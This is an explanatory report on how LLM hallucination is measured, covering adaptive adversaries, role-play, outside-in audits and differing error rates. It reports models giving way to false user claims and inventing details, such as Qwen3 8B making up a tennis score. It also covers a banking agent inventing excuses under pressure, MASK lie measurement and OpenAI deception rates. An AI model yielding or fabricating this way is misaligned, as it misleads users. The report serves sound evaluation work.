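| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.5% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.7% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.7% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.4% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51.3% | 62.4% |

Hallucination rates over the whole benchmark ranged from 29.1% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 59.0% for Qwen3. These rates are based on failed rubric items, not the share of replies that contain an invention. For example, the rubric for the CRHI question also requires the reply to discuss kidney function. A model that rejected the made-up index but did not discuss kidney function would fail one of three items and have a hallucination rate of 33% on that question, although it had invented nothing.

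Gemini and DeepSeek helped run the test and were also tested. Gemini may have more easily recognized traps it had written, and DeepSeek may have graded its own replies generously. Neither effect explains Claude's lead on the conversations, but Gemini's narrow lead on the case reports is less certain.

*MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies scripted pressure in six-turn conversations about images. The third turn is a question about something that isn't in the image, the next two build on it, and the last is an instruction to look again. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 62% on the first turn to 11% on the fifth, then rose to 74% on the sixth. GPT-5's fell from 68% to 49%, then rose to 78%, though GPT-5 was also the judge. The recovery suggests that the models could still use the image. But the questions change from turn to turn, so pressure may not explain the whole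 fall. Gemini's accuracy had already dropped to 35% on the second turn, before the main false claim.

### Fixed and adaptive tests on the same models

*Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared fixed messages with an adaptive adversary, a small language model that sent messages to a target model and received a reward whenever the target failed. Over a few thousand messages, the adversary learned which ones made that target fail.

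In one task, the target answered a factual question correctly and the user then objected. The target failed if it wrongly admitted a mistake. The fixed messages came from a benchmark released in February 2024:

| Target model | Fixed messages | Adaptive, one message | Adaptive, two messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.6% | 58.0% | 35.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 46.1% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0% | 51.6% | 42.0% |
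| Qwen3 14B | 0.0% | 35.2% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.4% | 18.3% | 20.6% |

In tests with the fixed messages, the four newer models seemed to have almost stopped making this error. Tests with the adaptive adversary showed that they still made it often when the user objected in a different way.

This advantage didn't carry over fully to a second task, which tested whether the target remembered a preference the user had stated earlier. Fixed messages caused failures in 40%, 40% and 35% of cases for the three smallest models, compared with 25%, 22% and 20% for two adaptive messages. The adaptive adversary did better only on the two largest models. With 20 test cases, each case accounts for five percentage points, so these differences are uncertain. But the results don't support the paper's general claim that fixed tests find few or no failures.

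The adaptive adversary also needed thousands of messages to learn from, while the fixed test for the first task has only 73 cases. The adversary practised on the same 73 questions that the researchers used to score it. This is a reasonable way to find weaknesses, but the success rate could be lower on new questions. In a further experiment on Mistral, both the success rate and the gain from each message fell as the adversary's messages per conversation increased from one to three.

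Some tools automate the whole loop without training an adversary for each model. One is Petri, which Anthropic released as open source in October 2025. The tester describes a situation, and an "auditor" model plays the user and simulates any tools in a conversation with the target. The auditor can go back to an earlier point and try another message. A judge then scores the finished conversation for various kinds of bad behaviour. The simulated investigations of Claude Opus 5 described earlier work similarly. Their input hallucination score doesn't cover invented quotations from books, so a tester looking for those would need to give the judge a separate instruction.

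### How many attempts it took

An adversary that can try again will eventually find rare failures. With a probability *p* of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts follows the same formula as the response-level rate:

chance of success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

| Attempts | 2% chance per attempt | 4% chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4% |
| 10 | 18% | 34% |
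| 50 | 64% | 87% |
| 200 | 98% | more than 99.9% |

A tester who makes 50 attempts against the first model could correctly report a success rate of either 2% per attempt or 64% for at least one success in 50. Neither is the rate at which users get invented answers, since most users don't press a model in this way. The test shows that someone can make the model invent an answer, and that this takes about 50 attempts on average.

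The table also shows why models should be compared after the same number of attempts. The second model fails twice as often per attempt, but after 200 attempts both have almost certainly failed at least once. A tester should therefore report the adversary's success rate after several different numbers of attempts, and count every message the adversary sent, including those in conversations it abandoned or rewound.

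If 50 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be almost 6% per attempt.

Real attempts are often not independent. An average success rate of 2% could mean that an attempt has a 2% chance of working on every question, or that attempts always work on 2% of questions and never on the rest. In the second case, 50 attempts on one randomly chosen question would still have only a 2% chance of success. An adversary that learns from failed attempts raises the chance of success instead, because its later attempts are more likely to work. Measuring success directly at each number of attempts is safer than calculating it from a single rate.

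### Inventing an answer and giving way

A model under pressure can give way, by agreeing with a user who says its correct answer is wrong, without inventing anything. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* includes an example in which a model gave way and also invented a detail. Qwen3 8B correctly said that Novak Djokovic won the men's singles at the 2021 Australian Open, and it kept to this answer after the first objection. When the user then claimed that Alexander Zverev had won, the model apologized and agreed. It added that Zverev had beaten Djokovic 6–3, 6–2, 6–3, a score it invented, since the user hadn't mentioned one.

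As with false premises, the tester needs the model's answer without pressure. In MASK, a benchmark that Richard Ren and colleagues released in 2025, the tester first asks a factual question neutrally, in several ways, and treats a consistent answer as the model's belief. In a separate conversation, a scripted prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, such as protecting the reputation of a company it works for. If the model contradicts its recorded belief, the answer counts as a lie, even if the belief was wrong. A model that sincerely repeats a misconception in both conversations is inaccurate but honest. In the original results, larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

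The same comparison works with an adaptive adversary:

| Answer without pressure | Answer under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The same | The model resisted |
| Correct | The user's false claim | It gave way |
| Correct | A false claim with new details | It gave way and invented the details |
| "I don't know" | A specific false answer of its own | It confabulated |
| False | The same | It repeated an existing error |

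The first column records the model's answers under neutral conditions, which may not reflect everything it has stored. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) also starts from correct answers and then uses follow-ups meant to change them, so it mainly tests whether models yield to pressure.

Graders can also record the two failures separately. The rubric in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) has one score for whether an answer contradicts its source and another for whether it adds unsupported specifics, such as dates, names or quotations. In the tennis example, a grader with a reliable match report would mark both. If the model had only agreed that Zverev won, the grader would mark a contradiction, but would need to know that the name came from the user to avoid marking it as an added specific.

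### How strong the adversary should be

A test can put so much pressure on a model that it has no honest way to reply. Rodríguez and colleagues deliberately created this situation by gradually removing the banking agent's data and forbidding it to drop its role, cite company policy or take back earlier claims. At the strongest settings, only an invented excuse satisfied every instruction. The instructions also included hints and examples of such excuses. At the four mildest settings, the agent invented nothing in 360 turns.

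The strongest settings are therefore poor evidence about ordinary chatbots, but they are still relevant. Rodríguez and colleagues point out that companies often tell an agent to stay in character, protect data and avoid sending customers elsewhere. If the company's database fails, these rules can conflict even without an adversary. A company can test for this by running its agent with its real instructions and the database switched off. In a general comparison of models, "I don't know" should always be an acceptable reply.

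Unnatural messages are another problem. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, built an adaptive tester that alters images and questions until models hallucinate more. Its changes made the average prompt about 17 times as long. *SECA* (2025) criticizes earlier methods for producing unrealistic prompts and looks instead for natural rewordings with the same meaning. Strange prompts can still reveal a weakness, but it may never affect anyone. A tester who wants to learn what ordinary users would encounter could limit the adversary to messages that a mistaken or impatient person might write, and have people check a sample of them.

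### Comparing unequal conversations

An adaptive adversary responds to each model differently, so one model may face harder messages than another. The comparison can still be fair if the adversary has the same goals, rules and budget each time. The result describes a model's resistance to that adversary, and the models might rank differently against another.

The tester needs to run several conversations for each goal, because small early differences can change the outcome. The tester can also pool the messages that worked on each model and send the whole set to every model as a script. Using only the messages that worked on one model would make that model look worse, just as a set built from an older model's errors favours a newer one. Some saved messages won't fit the new replies, such as a question about a grave in a plot that doesn't have one, and the tester should leave these out for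 every model.

### Role-play and fiction

An adversary may get a model to invent something by asking it to. If the adversary says, "Imagine what the novel might be about," and the model makes up a plot, the model hasn't hallucinated, because it was following an instruction and didn't present the plot as fact. A grader that sees only the final reply could easily count the plot as a hallucination, so the grader should read the whole conversation. The rules for the adversary should also forbid requests for fiction.

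The boundary is less clear when a model has been playing a part for many turns. The tester can follow each apparent success with a plain question, such as "Is that a real quotation from a published book?" If the answer is that the line was made up for the story, the tester can classify the original reply as role-play. If the answer is that the line is real, the model has made a false statement of fact. The tester should record this answer separately, because the question may prompt the model to correct an earlier invention that a user would have believed.

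An assigned character also doesn't excuse everything an agent invents. The banking agent was instructed to act as a member of staff, but a customer would reasonably believe its story about the billing module. The grader should therefore ask what the person was led to believe, rather than whether the model was playing a character.

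## Tests built outside the developer

In an outside-in test, people independent of the developer write and run the test, using only the access that users or customers have. They can't inspect the model's training data or internal activations. Developers have the best data for measuring hallucination. OpenAI, for example, can test a new model on real conversations that users flagged, which nobody outside the company can read. But a developer also decides which of its results to publish, while outside testers can publish theirs without the developer's approval.

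### What makes a test independent

A tester can be independent of the developer in some ways and not in others. Independence depends on who writes the questions, who runs them, who grades the answers, who pays for the work, and whether the developer has seen the questions in advance. Phare, for example, comes from researchers who don't work for the developers they tested, but it used three of the tested models as graders.

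The last two points caused a dispute over FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. The research institute Epoch AI built it, but OpenAI paid for it and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only after OpenAI announced a record score in December 2024. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement, but outsiders could not check whether it had.

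### The public product and the programming interface

An outside tester can reach a model through the public product, such as the ChatGPT website, or through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send messages to the model directly. Each leaves something unknown:

| | Public product | API |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The developer's system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users often can't read | The tester's own instructions, or none |
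| Web search | The product may decide when to search | The tester can often turn search on or off, but it may differ from the product's search |
| Model version | The developer can change it without notice | The tester can often request a dated version, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 |
| User's details | Location, subscription and earlier chats may affect the answer | Usually none |
| Scale | Slow, unless the tester automates it | Thousands of questions in a day |

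A test through the API is easier to repeat than a test of the product, where another tester may get different answers a week later. But the API may leave out instructions, search or safeguards that change the product's answers, so a test of the product is closer to what users see.

Anthropic raised this objection to a test of the voting information that chatbots gave before the US midterm elections of November 2026. The consultancy Dewey Square Group ran the test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, putting voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search features. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported that 13.9% of the October answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. Claude was wrong or outdated on about one in three voting questions, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. If each product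 answered the same number of questions, the other four had an average error rate of about 7%.

In one example, Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan that were later than the real ones. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active, because IFPG had done part of the research through the API. IFPG replied that it had checked Claude's answers through both the API and the website and found them comparable.

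Such a comparison is the right way to answer the objection, but IFPG described it as an internal study, so readers can't judge how thorough it was. A stronger reply would publish results for the same questions sent through both routes on the same day. In its statement, Microsoft didn't dispute the figures for Copilot, but said it had improved how Copilot responds to election questions and was still testing it.

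Tests run through a chatbot's website may not show what every user sees. *Evaluating free AI chatbots on civic and human rights topics*, a study with expert graders in 15 countries, tested the free versions of eight chatbots without special instructions, to imitate typical use. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* warns that a user's subscription, location, language and previous conversations can all affect the result. A paying customer may therefore see different answers than the graders did.

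### The Stanford study of legal research tools

A developer can refuse to give outside researchers access. In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford set out to test AI research tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell to lawyers. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations. Thomson Reuters at first refused to let the researchers test its Westlaw tool, so they tested another of its products, Ask Practical Law AI. The company gave them access to the Westlaw tool after they published their first results.

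The researchers asked 202 legal questions and counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or its source didn't support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and the Westlaw tool on about 33%. GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, hallucinated on 43%. Access to real documents seems to have helped, but not enough to justify the tools' advertising.

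Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests had found the Westlaw tool to be about 90% accurate. Both figures could be right, because the Stanford test deliberately included difficult questions, some with false premises. Outsiders could examine only the Stanford test, because the researchers described their questions and the company's test was internal. The products have since changed, so these rates are now mainly of historical interest.

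### Full Fact's daily questions

Most outside tests collect answers once, but Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asks models the same questions every day. In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, it promises a public benchmark that others can audit, with the results published in full.

The first report, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, came out in October 2026 and covers ten weeks of testing. Full Fact's staff graded repeated answers to 22 questions by hand, against five criteria:

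- **Factuality:** whether the claims are accurate and fit the evidence.
- **Transparency:** whether the chatbot cites good sources and admits uncertainty.
- **Timeliness:** whether the information is current.
- **Consistency:** whether the answer stays materially the same over time and across different wordings.
- **Civic responsibility:** whether answers about democratic questions are balanced and avoid spreading misinformation.

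The five chatbots were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the findings. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed topics such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

Full Fact describes the results as mixed. The chatbots answered many questions reliably, and none of them repeated the main falsehoods connected with the more sensitive topics. But they sometimes gave old information as current, or described a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as though it applied everywhere. One model failed to give a coherent answer at all. TRT Haber gives these examples of errors:

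| Question | Wrong answer | Correct information |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the prime minister? | DeepSeek named Keir Starmer on 15 September 2026 | Andy Burnham had taken over in July |
| How much money do asylum seekers get? | Gemini and Claude sometimes gave £8.86 a week | The rate had been £9.95 since June 2025 |
| How many migrants arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026? | Gemini said 12,210 on 4 August | That figure also includes arrivals on 1 August |
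| When did England last win a major football trophy? | Several models said 2022 on some days | The women's team won the European Championship in 2025 |

All four are false statements presented as fact, so they are hallucinations in the broad sense, but none is clearly a confabulation. Three of the wrong answers had once been true, and the small-boats figure came from a reasoning error. Gemini correctly subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from 14,526, the total up to 1 August, but that total included one day too many. A benchmark like this measures how far people can rely on a chatbot for current information, which depends on more than whether it invents facts.

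When asked the football question every day, several models gave the right year on some days and the wrong year on others, so a test on a single day could have recorded the same model as either right or wrong. The daily results don't show why the answers changed. The cause may be chance variation in the model's output, different search results, or an update by the developer.

To find out why answers change from day to day, a tester can ask the same question many times within an hour. If the answers vary as much in that hour as they do between days, chance alone can explain the changes. If they are stable within each day but change between days, an update or different search results are more likely causes. Repeating the question through an API, with a fixed model version and search turned off, would help separate those two causes.

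Asking the same 22 questions repeatedly doesn't make up for having so few. Sending them to five chatbots every day for ten weeks produces 7,700 answers, but a chatbot that always fails one question still has an error rate of at least 4.5%. The benchmark is therefore much better at detecting changes in particular answers than at estimating how often a chatbot is wrong in general.

### False claims that are still spreading

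Full Fact (2026) published a separate check in August, with a less favourable result. It asked several models about fake images and false claims circulating online, both before and after publishing its own fact checks of them. The models made dozens of major errors, and some models repeated misinformation even after Full Fact had corrected it.

This is consistent with the October finding that no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods on sensitive topics. A long-running false claim about asylum seekers has usually attracted many corrections, which a model can learn in training or find by searching, while a picture generated yesterday may have none. The August questions came from material that fact-checkers had flagged as false or misleading, so the number of errors doesn't show how often chatbots make mistakes in everyday use.

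NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and tracks false claims, found that AI tools' answers changed as corrections appeared. In October 2026, Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated a baseless accusation against a Texas candidate, according to UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors*, which cites The Japan Times. After fact-checkers had widely debunked the accusation, the same tools cited their work. Microsoft said reliable information was lacking at the time of the first test. That explains the missing correction, but the tool could still have said that it couldn't confirm the accusation.

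Outsiders also publish favourable results. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and NewsGuard researchers asked chatbots and search engines 30 questions about false narratives from China, Iran and Russia, and concluded that the chatbots did surprisingly well. The narratives first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so fact-checkers had months to respond to some of them before the test.

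### News answers graded by journalists

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, used journalists as graders. In the first study, which the BBC published in February 2025, BBC journalists reviewed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to Tech.co, they found significant issues in 51% of the answers and factual errors in 19% of those that cited BBC content. The Decoder suggested adding independent reviewers and measuring how often people make similar mistakes.

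The second study, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), covers the same four assistants on a much larger scale. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, graded more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion. The German broadcaster DW, which took part, reported that 31% of the answers had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major factual errors.

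The figure that most news reports repeated was 45%, the share of answers with at least one significant issue of any kind. TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* described these as answers that "contain errors", but an answer could also be in this group because it lacked a source. The rates for each assistant, from Tech Brew (2025), show how much this matters:

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing problem |
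|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The average of the first column is 45%, or 34% without Gemini. Most of Gemini's problems involved sourcing, which includes giving no source. An answer without a source may still be true, so 76% isn't Gemini's hallucination rate. The 20% of answers with major factual errors is closer to a hallucination rate for the four assistants together, although some of those errors were outdated facts rather than inventions.

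The journalists were well qualified to judge answers about their own reporting. But their employers compete with AI assistants for audiences, and might benefit if people trusted the assistants less. This could make the journalists stricter with all four assistants, which would raise the overall rate. They had less reason to favour Perplexity over Gemini, so the ranking is easier to trust than the overall rate. Spreading the work over 22 broadcasters reduces the influence of any one newsroom, but it doesn't correct for an interest they share.

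The drop in the headline figure from 51% to 45% is weak evidence of progress because the second study involved different broadcasters, languages and questions. Both figures are also out of date, because the first study tested products from December 2024 and the second tested those from 2025.

### An audit of a document-search assistant

An organization that builds an assistant on someone else's model can test the whole system before releasing it. The United Nations International Computing Centre (UNICC) did this with an assistant that uses World Bank documents to answer questions and runs on Apertus, an open model from the Swiss AI Initiative. *Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM-RAG Deployment* (Dandapani, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes the evaluation, in which UNICC worked with the Swiss university EPFL and ran GPT-5 with the same document search for comparison.

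One part of the audit tested whether the assistant would correct politically loaded false premises. For example, if a document reports that a road programme raised school attendance, a question with a true premise might be "Given that the programme raised attendance, which region gained most?", while one with a false premise might begin "Given that the programme lowered attendance". A good reply to the false version corrects the premise before going further.

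Apertus accepted 92.7% of the false premises. When Dandapani and colleagues counted only the cases where it had answered the true version correctly, it accepted 53.3%.

The first figure estimates how often the assistant would fail to correct someone who asked this kind of question. It includes cases where the assistant didn't have or couldn't find the right information, and so had little basis for objecting. The second figure, which is still more than half, excludes most of those cases, so it is better evidence that the assistant goes along with users even when it can find the truth.

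The two figures also reveal how small the second group is. Even if Apertus accepted every false premise outside that group, the group's share of the questions, *s*, would have to satisfy:

0.533 × *s* + 1 × (1 − *s*) ≥ 0.927

Apertus had shown that it could correctly answer the true version of at most about 16% of the false-premise questions. Weak knowledge or poor document search may be as serious a problem as agreeing with users.

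Even the 53.3% may include some search failures. The assistant uses the question to find documents, so changing "raised" to "lowered" could bring up different passages. A tester could check this by giving the model the same passages for both versions of the question.

Another part of the audit used questions that the World Bank documents do answer. Apertus's answers were about as similar in meaning to the reference answers as GPT-5's, but 15 to 27 percentage points less correct, mainly because Apertus attached facts from the documents to the wrong things. An answer that gives the right loan amount for the wrong country, for example, can closely resemble the correct one. Measuring only similarity would therefore hide much of the difference in correctness.

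Apertus was also much less likely than GPT-5 to abstain when the documents couldn't answer a question. It declined or asked for clarification 49 to 51 percentage points less often, both on 496 questions related to the documents and on 200 unrelated trivia questions. The trivia answers weren't necessarily false, but UNICC had specified that the assistant should answer only from its documents.

Dandapani and colleagues call the audit independent, but UNICC built the assistant and EPFL helped to develop Apertus, so by a strict definition it is partly a developer's own test. The results were unfavourable, so the auditors probably did not set out to flatter the system, and they have released their test materials so that others can check the work.

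### Testers with something to sell

Some outside testers sell products or services related to the problem they measure. Vectara sells software for searching company documents and has a commercial version of HHEM, its classifier for grading summaries. For its leaderboard, Vectara has each model summarize a set of documents, then reports the share of summaries that HHEM marks as unsupported.

In November 2025, Vectara replaced the leaderboard's original set of about 1,000 short documents with more than 7,700 articles, including much longer texts and covering fields such as law, medicine and finance. Hallucination rates rose on the harder material, exceeding 10% for several leading reasoning models. Results from the two sets therefore aren't comparable, although people still quote the old results.

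Vectara's interest is similar to the broadcasters'. High hallucination rates help sell its products, but it has no obvious reason to prefer one large developer's model to another's. The classifier is a greater risk to the ranking. An open version of HHEM did only moderately well against human labels in Tamber and colleagues' tests. If the classifier misjudges one model's writing style more than another's, the order could be wrong even if Vectara is unbiased. A buyer can check this by having people grade a sample of summaries from each model.

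Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, also uses its own automatic grader. In May 2026 it published results for more than 3,100 news questions. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports at least one factual error in about 30% of the answers. The rates were about 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. The overall rate for election questions was nearly 36%, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*.

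The Straits Times also quotes a finding that answers about elections failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection" 90% of the time. Like the EBU's 45%, this figure combines different faults. An accurate answer that cites a poor source counts as a failure, so the 36% is more relevant to hallucination.

IFPG found a clear factual error in only 5.1% of answers across all its election questions. It tested a different group of products several months after Forum AI did, and may have set a higher bar for calling something a clear error. Forum AI counted an answer as having an error if even one date, number or attribution was wrong. Claude had a higher error rate than ChatGPT in both tests, so the tests agree more on this comparison than on how common errors are.

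Forum AI's chief executive, Campbell Brown, criticized AI companies for "grading their own homework". Forum AI calibrated its grader against human experts and has published its method, but outsiders also need to check the grades. Anthropic said it would welcome reviewing the underlying data, and the other three developers did not comment. Anthropic's request is reasonable, because a developer can't identify a grading mistake without reading the question, the answer and the reason for the grade.

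In a later round with eight chatbots, Forum AI found errors in nearly 40% of the election answers. UA.News reported that in this round Claude confused the congressman Don Davis with someone else and described him as a former school superintendent. Anyone can check that error, but the overall error rate is much harder for an outsider to confirm.

### Small samples and missing methods

Developers often object that an outside test is too small. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, but the test covered only ten claims. If each chatbot answered once per claim and they failed independently, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points. If they all failed on the same claims, the test would in effect have only ten results, and the margin would be about 28 points. The actual margin is probably somewhere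 between the two. NewsGuard also chose the claims because they were spreading, so they aren't a random sample of users' questions.

The Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, tested models with more than 22,000 questions about public services, such as how to apply for a welfare benefit, and compared the answers with the government's website. Many answers were correct, but the models rarely indicated when they lacked the information to answer, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. For instance, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B produced the false claim that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate always requires a court order.

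The institute generated its questions automatically, so even a large set may not resemble what people ask. A few hundred questions drawn at random from real enquiries could give a better estimate of the error rate that citizens would see.

A more basic problem is that some figures are published without a method. In 2026 the marketing agency Legal Guardian Digital ranked chatbots by reliability, and The Indian Express reported hallucination rates from the ranking of 13% for Perplexity, 14% for DeepSeek, 15% for Grok and about 30% for ChatGPT. The article doesn't give the number of questions, their wording, who graded the answers or the denominator.

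The ranking also combines hallucination with customer ratings, consistency and uptime (the share of time a service is working). Grok came second and DeepSeek third, even though DeepSeek had the lower hallucination rate. If each chatbot answered a separate random sample, distinguishing a rate of 13% from one of 15% would take about 2,300 questions per chatbot, so Perplexity's lead could easily be chance. It would be a mistake to repeat these rates as measurements without first finding out how the agency produced them.

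### Private and open questions

When a tester publishes every question and reference answer, other people can find mistakes and repeat the test. Other researchers can also reuse the questions, as Fan and colleagues did when they took most of HalluHard's legal questions from the Stanford study. But developers can train models on the same questions, so a high score may become weaker evidence each year that a model rarely hallucinates.

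Keeping the questions private makes it harder for developers to train on them, but readers then have to trust the tester. Neither readers nor developers can check whether a reference answer is wrong, whether the questions favour one model, or whether the tester dropped some after seeing the results. A commercial developer also still receives the questions during the test, as with AA-Omniscience.

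A tester can let others examine a test without publishing all of it. Artificial Analysis publishes a tenth of AA-Omniscience and keeps the rest private. NewsGuard has shared false claims and prompts with researchers who asked, so they can run similar tests. A tester could also let an outside auditor inspect the private questions and answers.

The tester can also publish a cryptographic hash of the questions before the test. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one letter produces a different code. When the tester later releases the questions, anyone can recalculate the code to confirm that the tester didn't swap or remove any after seeing the answers, though this doesn't show that the questions were fair.

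Testers can also write new questions faster than developers can train on them. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,100 questions over 14 days in February 2026, using BBC reports published the same day as the questions were written. The questions came from six regional services, in languages including Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. A model couldn't have learned these answers in training, and the researchers can release the questions afterwards without spoiling the test. But next month's questions may be easier or harder, so a different score doesn't necessarily mean the model has changed.

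Full Fact, by contrast, has published its 22 questions and reference answers, and plans more reports over the next year. If it keeps using the same questions, a developer could fix those 22 answers without making its chatbot more reliable on anything else. Full Fact could detect this by also asking a similar set of unpublished questions and comparing the results, as Artificial Analysis did with AA-Omniscience.

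## Why one model gets different results on different tests

Published error rates for GPT-5.2 Thinking, a reasoning model OpenAI released in December 2025, range from under 1% to almost 90%. The model is the same in each case, so most of the difference must come from how testers built and ran the tests.

### One model, four tests

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test in which a model with web access checks replies to prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations for factual errors. OpenAI gives the overall rates only in charts. Lyubimova reports them as errors in 0.8% of claims and major errors in 5.8% of responses. The 0.8% rate is consistent with the card's text, which gives a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five topics, including law and finance, with search on.

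Mashable reported a rate of 10.9% without search, according to *GPT‑5.2* (2025). This must be a response-level rate, because the corresponding figure with search is 5.8%.

| Questions | Search | Unit counted ÷ denominator | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-like prompts (OpenAI) | On | Claims with an error ÷ all claims | Model with web access | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT-like prompts (OpenAI) | On | Responses with a major error ÷ all responses | Model with web access | 5.8% |
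| ChatGPT-like prompts (OpenAI) | Off | Responses with a major error ÷ all responses | Model with web access | 10.9% |
| HalluHard | On | Unsupported claims ÷ checked claims (whole replies in coding) | GPT-5-mini with web access | 38.2% |
| HalluHard | Off | Unsupported claims ÷ checked claims (whole replies in coding) | GPT-5-mini with web access | 53.8% |
| AA-Omniscience | Off | Correct minus wrong answers, per 100 questions | Gemini 2.5 Flash with reference answers | −4 |
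| Questions about a missing image (OpenAI) | Not stated | Replies that attempt an answer ÷ all replies | Not stated | 54% or 88.8% |

The AA-Omniscience score, which comes from *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, means that wrong answers outnumbered correct ones by 4 per 100 questions. Slightly more than half of the model's answers were therefore wrong, leaving partly correct ones aside. Converting this score into the hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis uses requires the model's accuracy. The rate would be 73% if GPT-5.2 got 40% of the questions right, but 49% if it got 30% right.

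### Search, units and reasoning effort

OpenAI's 0.8% and HalluHard's 53.8% come from tests that differ in almost every way. Comparisons that change one thing at a time show how much of the gap each difference explains.

Search is the easiest factor to isolate, because both tests have results with and without it. On OpenAI's prompts, turning search on cut the response-level rate by nearly half, from 10.9% to 5.8%. On HalluHard, it cut the rate by less than a third. With search on in both tests, GPT-5.2 Thinking still did far worse on HalluHard.

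The gap is larger when both rates are measured per claim. HalluHard counts individual claims in law, research and medicine, so the comparable OpenAI figure is its claim-level rate. In those three fields, 45.7% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims failed with search on, compared with 0.8% on OpenAI's prompts. If errors were independent, about 95% of HalluHard replies with five checked claims would contain at least one failure.

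The tests also used different amounts of reasoning. OpenAI ran its factuality tests at maximum reasoning effort, according to *Introducing GPT-5.2*, while Fan and colleagues left the model on its default, medium. They compared effort settings only on law questions without search, where the hallucination rate was 33.5% at medium effort and 25.7% at high. If high effort reduced the rate by the same proportion across all three fields with search on, it would fall from 45.7% to about 35%. This is a rough guess, because low effort did better than medium in the same experiment.

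| GPT-5.2 Thinking, share of claims that failed | Rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| HalluHard, search off, medium effort | 60.9% | Measured |
| HalluHard, search on, medium effort | 45.7% | Measured |
| HalluHard, search on, high effort | About 35% | Inferred from law questions |
| OpenAI's prompts, search on, maximum effort | 0.8% | Measured |

Search therefore explains about 15 percentage points of the gap, and reasoning effort perhaps another 11. The other 34 or so probably come from HalluHard's harder questions, citation requirement and stricter definition of an error. How much each of these contributes is unknown, because no published experiment gives GPT-5.2 Thinking both sets of questions with the same instructions and grader.

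### Questions and graders

OpenAI's results on deception illustrate how much the choice of prompts can matter. OpenAI counts a reply as deceptive if, for example, the model invents a fact or citation or misreports what a tool returned. GPT-5.2 Thinking's replies were deceptive 1.6% of the time in ordinary traffic before the release, and 5.4% of the time on prompts resembling traffic that had led to deception before.

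The gap isn't limited to GPT-5.2. An older model, gpt-5-thinking, got 3.7% of its claims wrong when it wrote biographies for FActScore, but about 73% of its claims failed in HalluHard's three cited fields. The model had no search in either test and both figures are percentages of claims, so the questions, the instructions and the grading must account for nearly all of the difference.

OpenAI's grader looks for factual errors, while HalluHard fails any claim that the cited source doesn't fully support. One claim cited a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck for the advice that teachers should help struggling students with guiding questions, and gave some examples from physics. HalluHard's judge rejected the claim because the examples aren't in the book, but another automatic judge and the human annotators accepted it. A grader that looked only for false statements would probably have accepted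 it too.

Grading mistakes can explain only part of the gap. HalluHard's judge disagreed with the annotators on about 12% of claims when deciding whether a source supported them, so in that sample its mistakes could shift the rate by about 12 points at most. OpenAI warns that its grading models make errors too, but they would have to miss more than 98% of false claims to turn a true rate of 45.7% into a measured 0.8%. These limits apply only to mistakes under each test's own standard, so they don't show how the rates would change if both tests used the same one.

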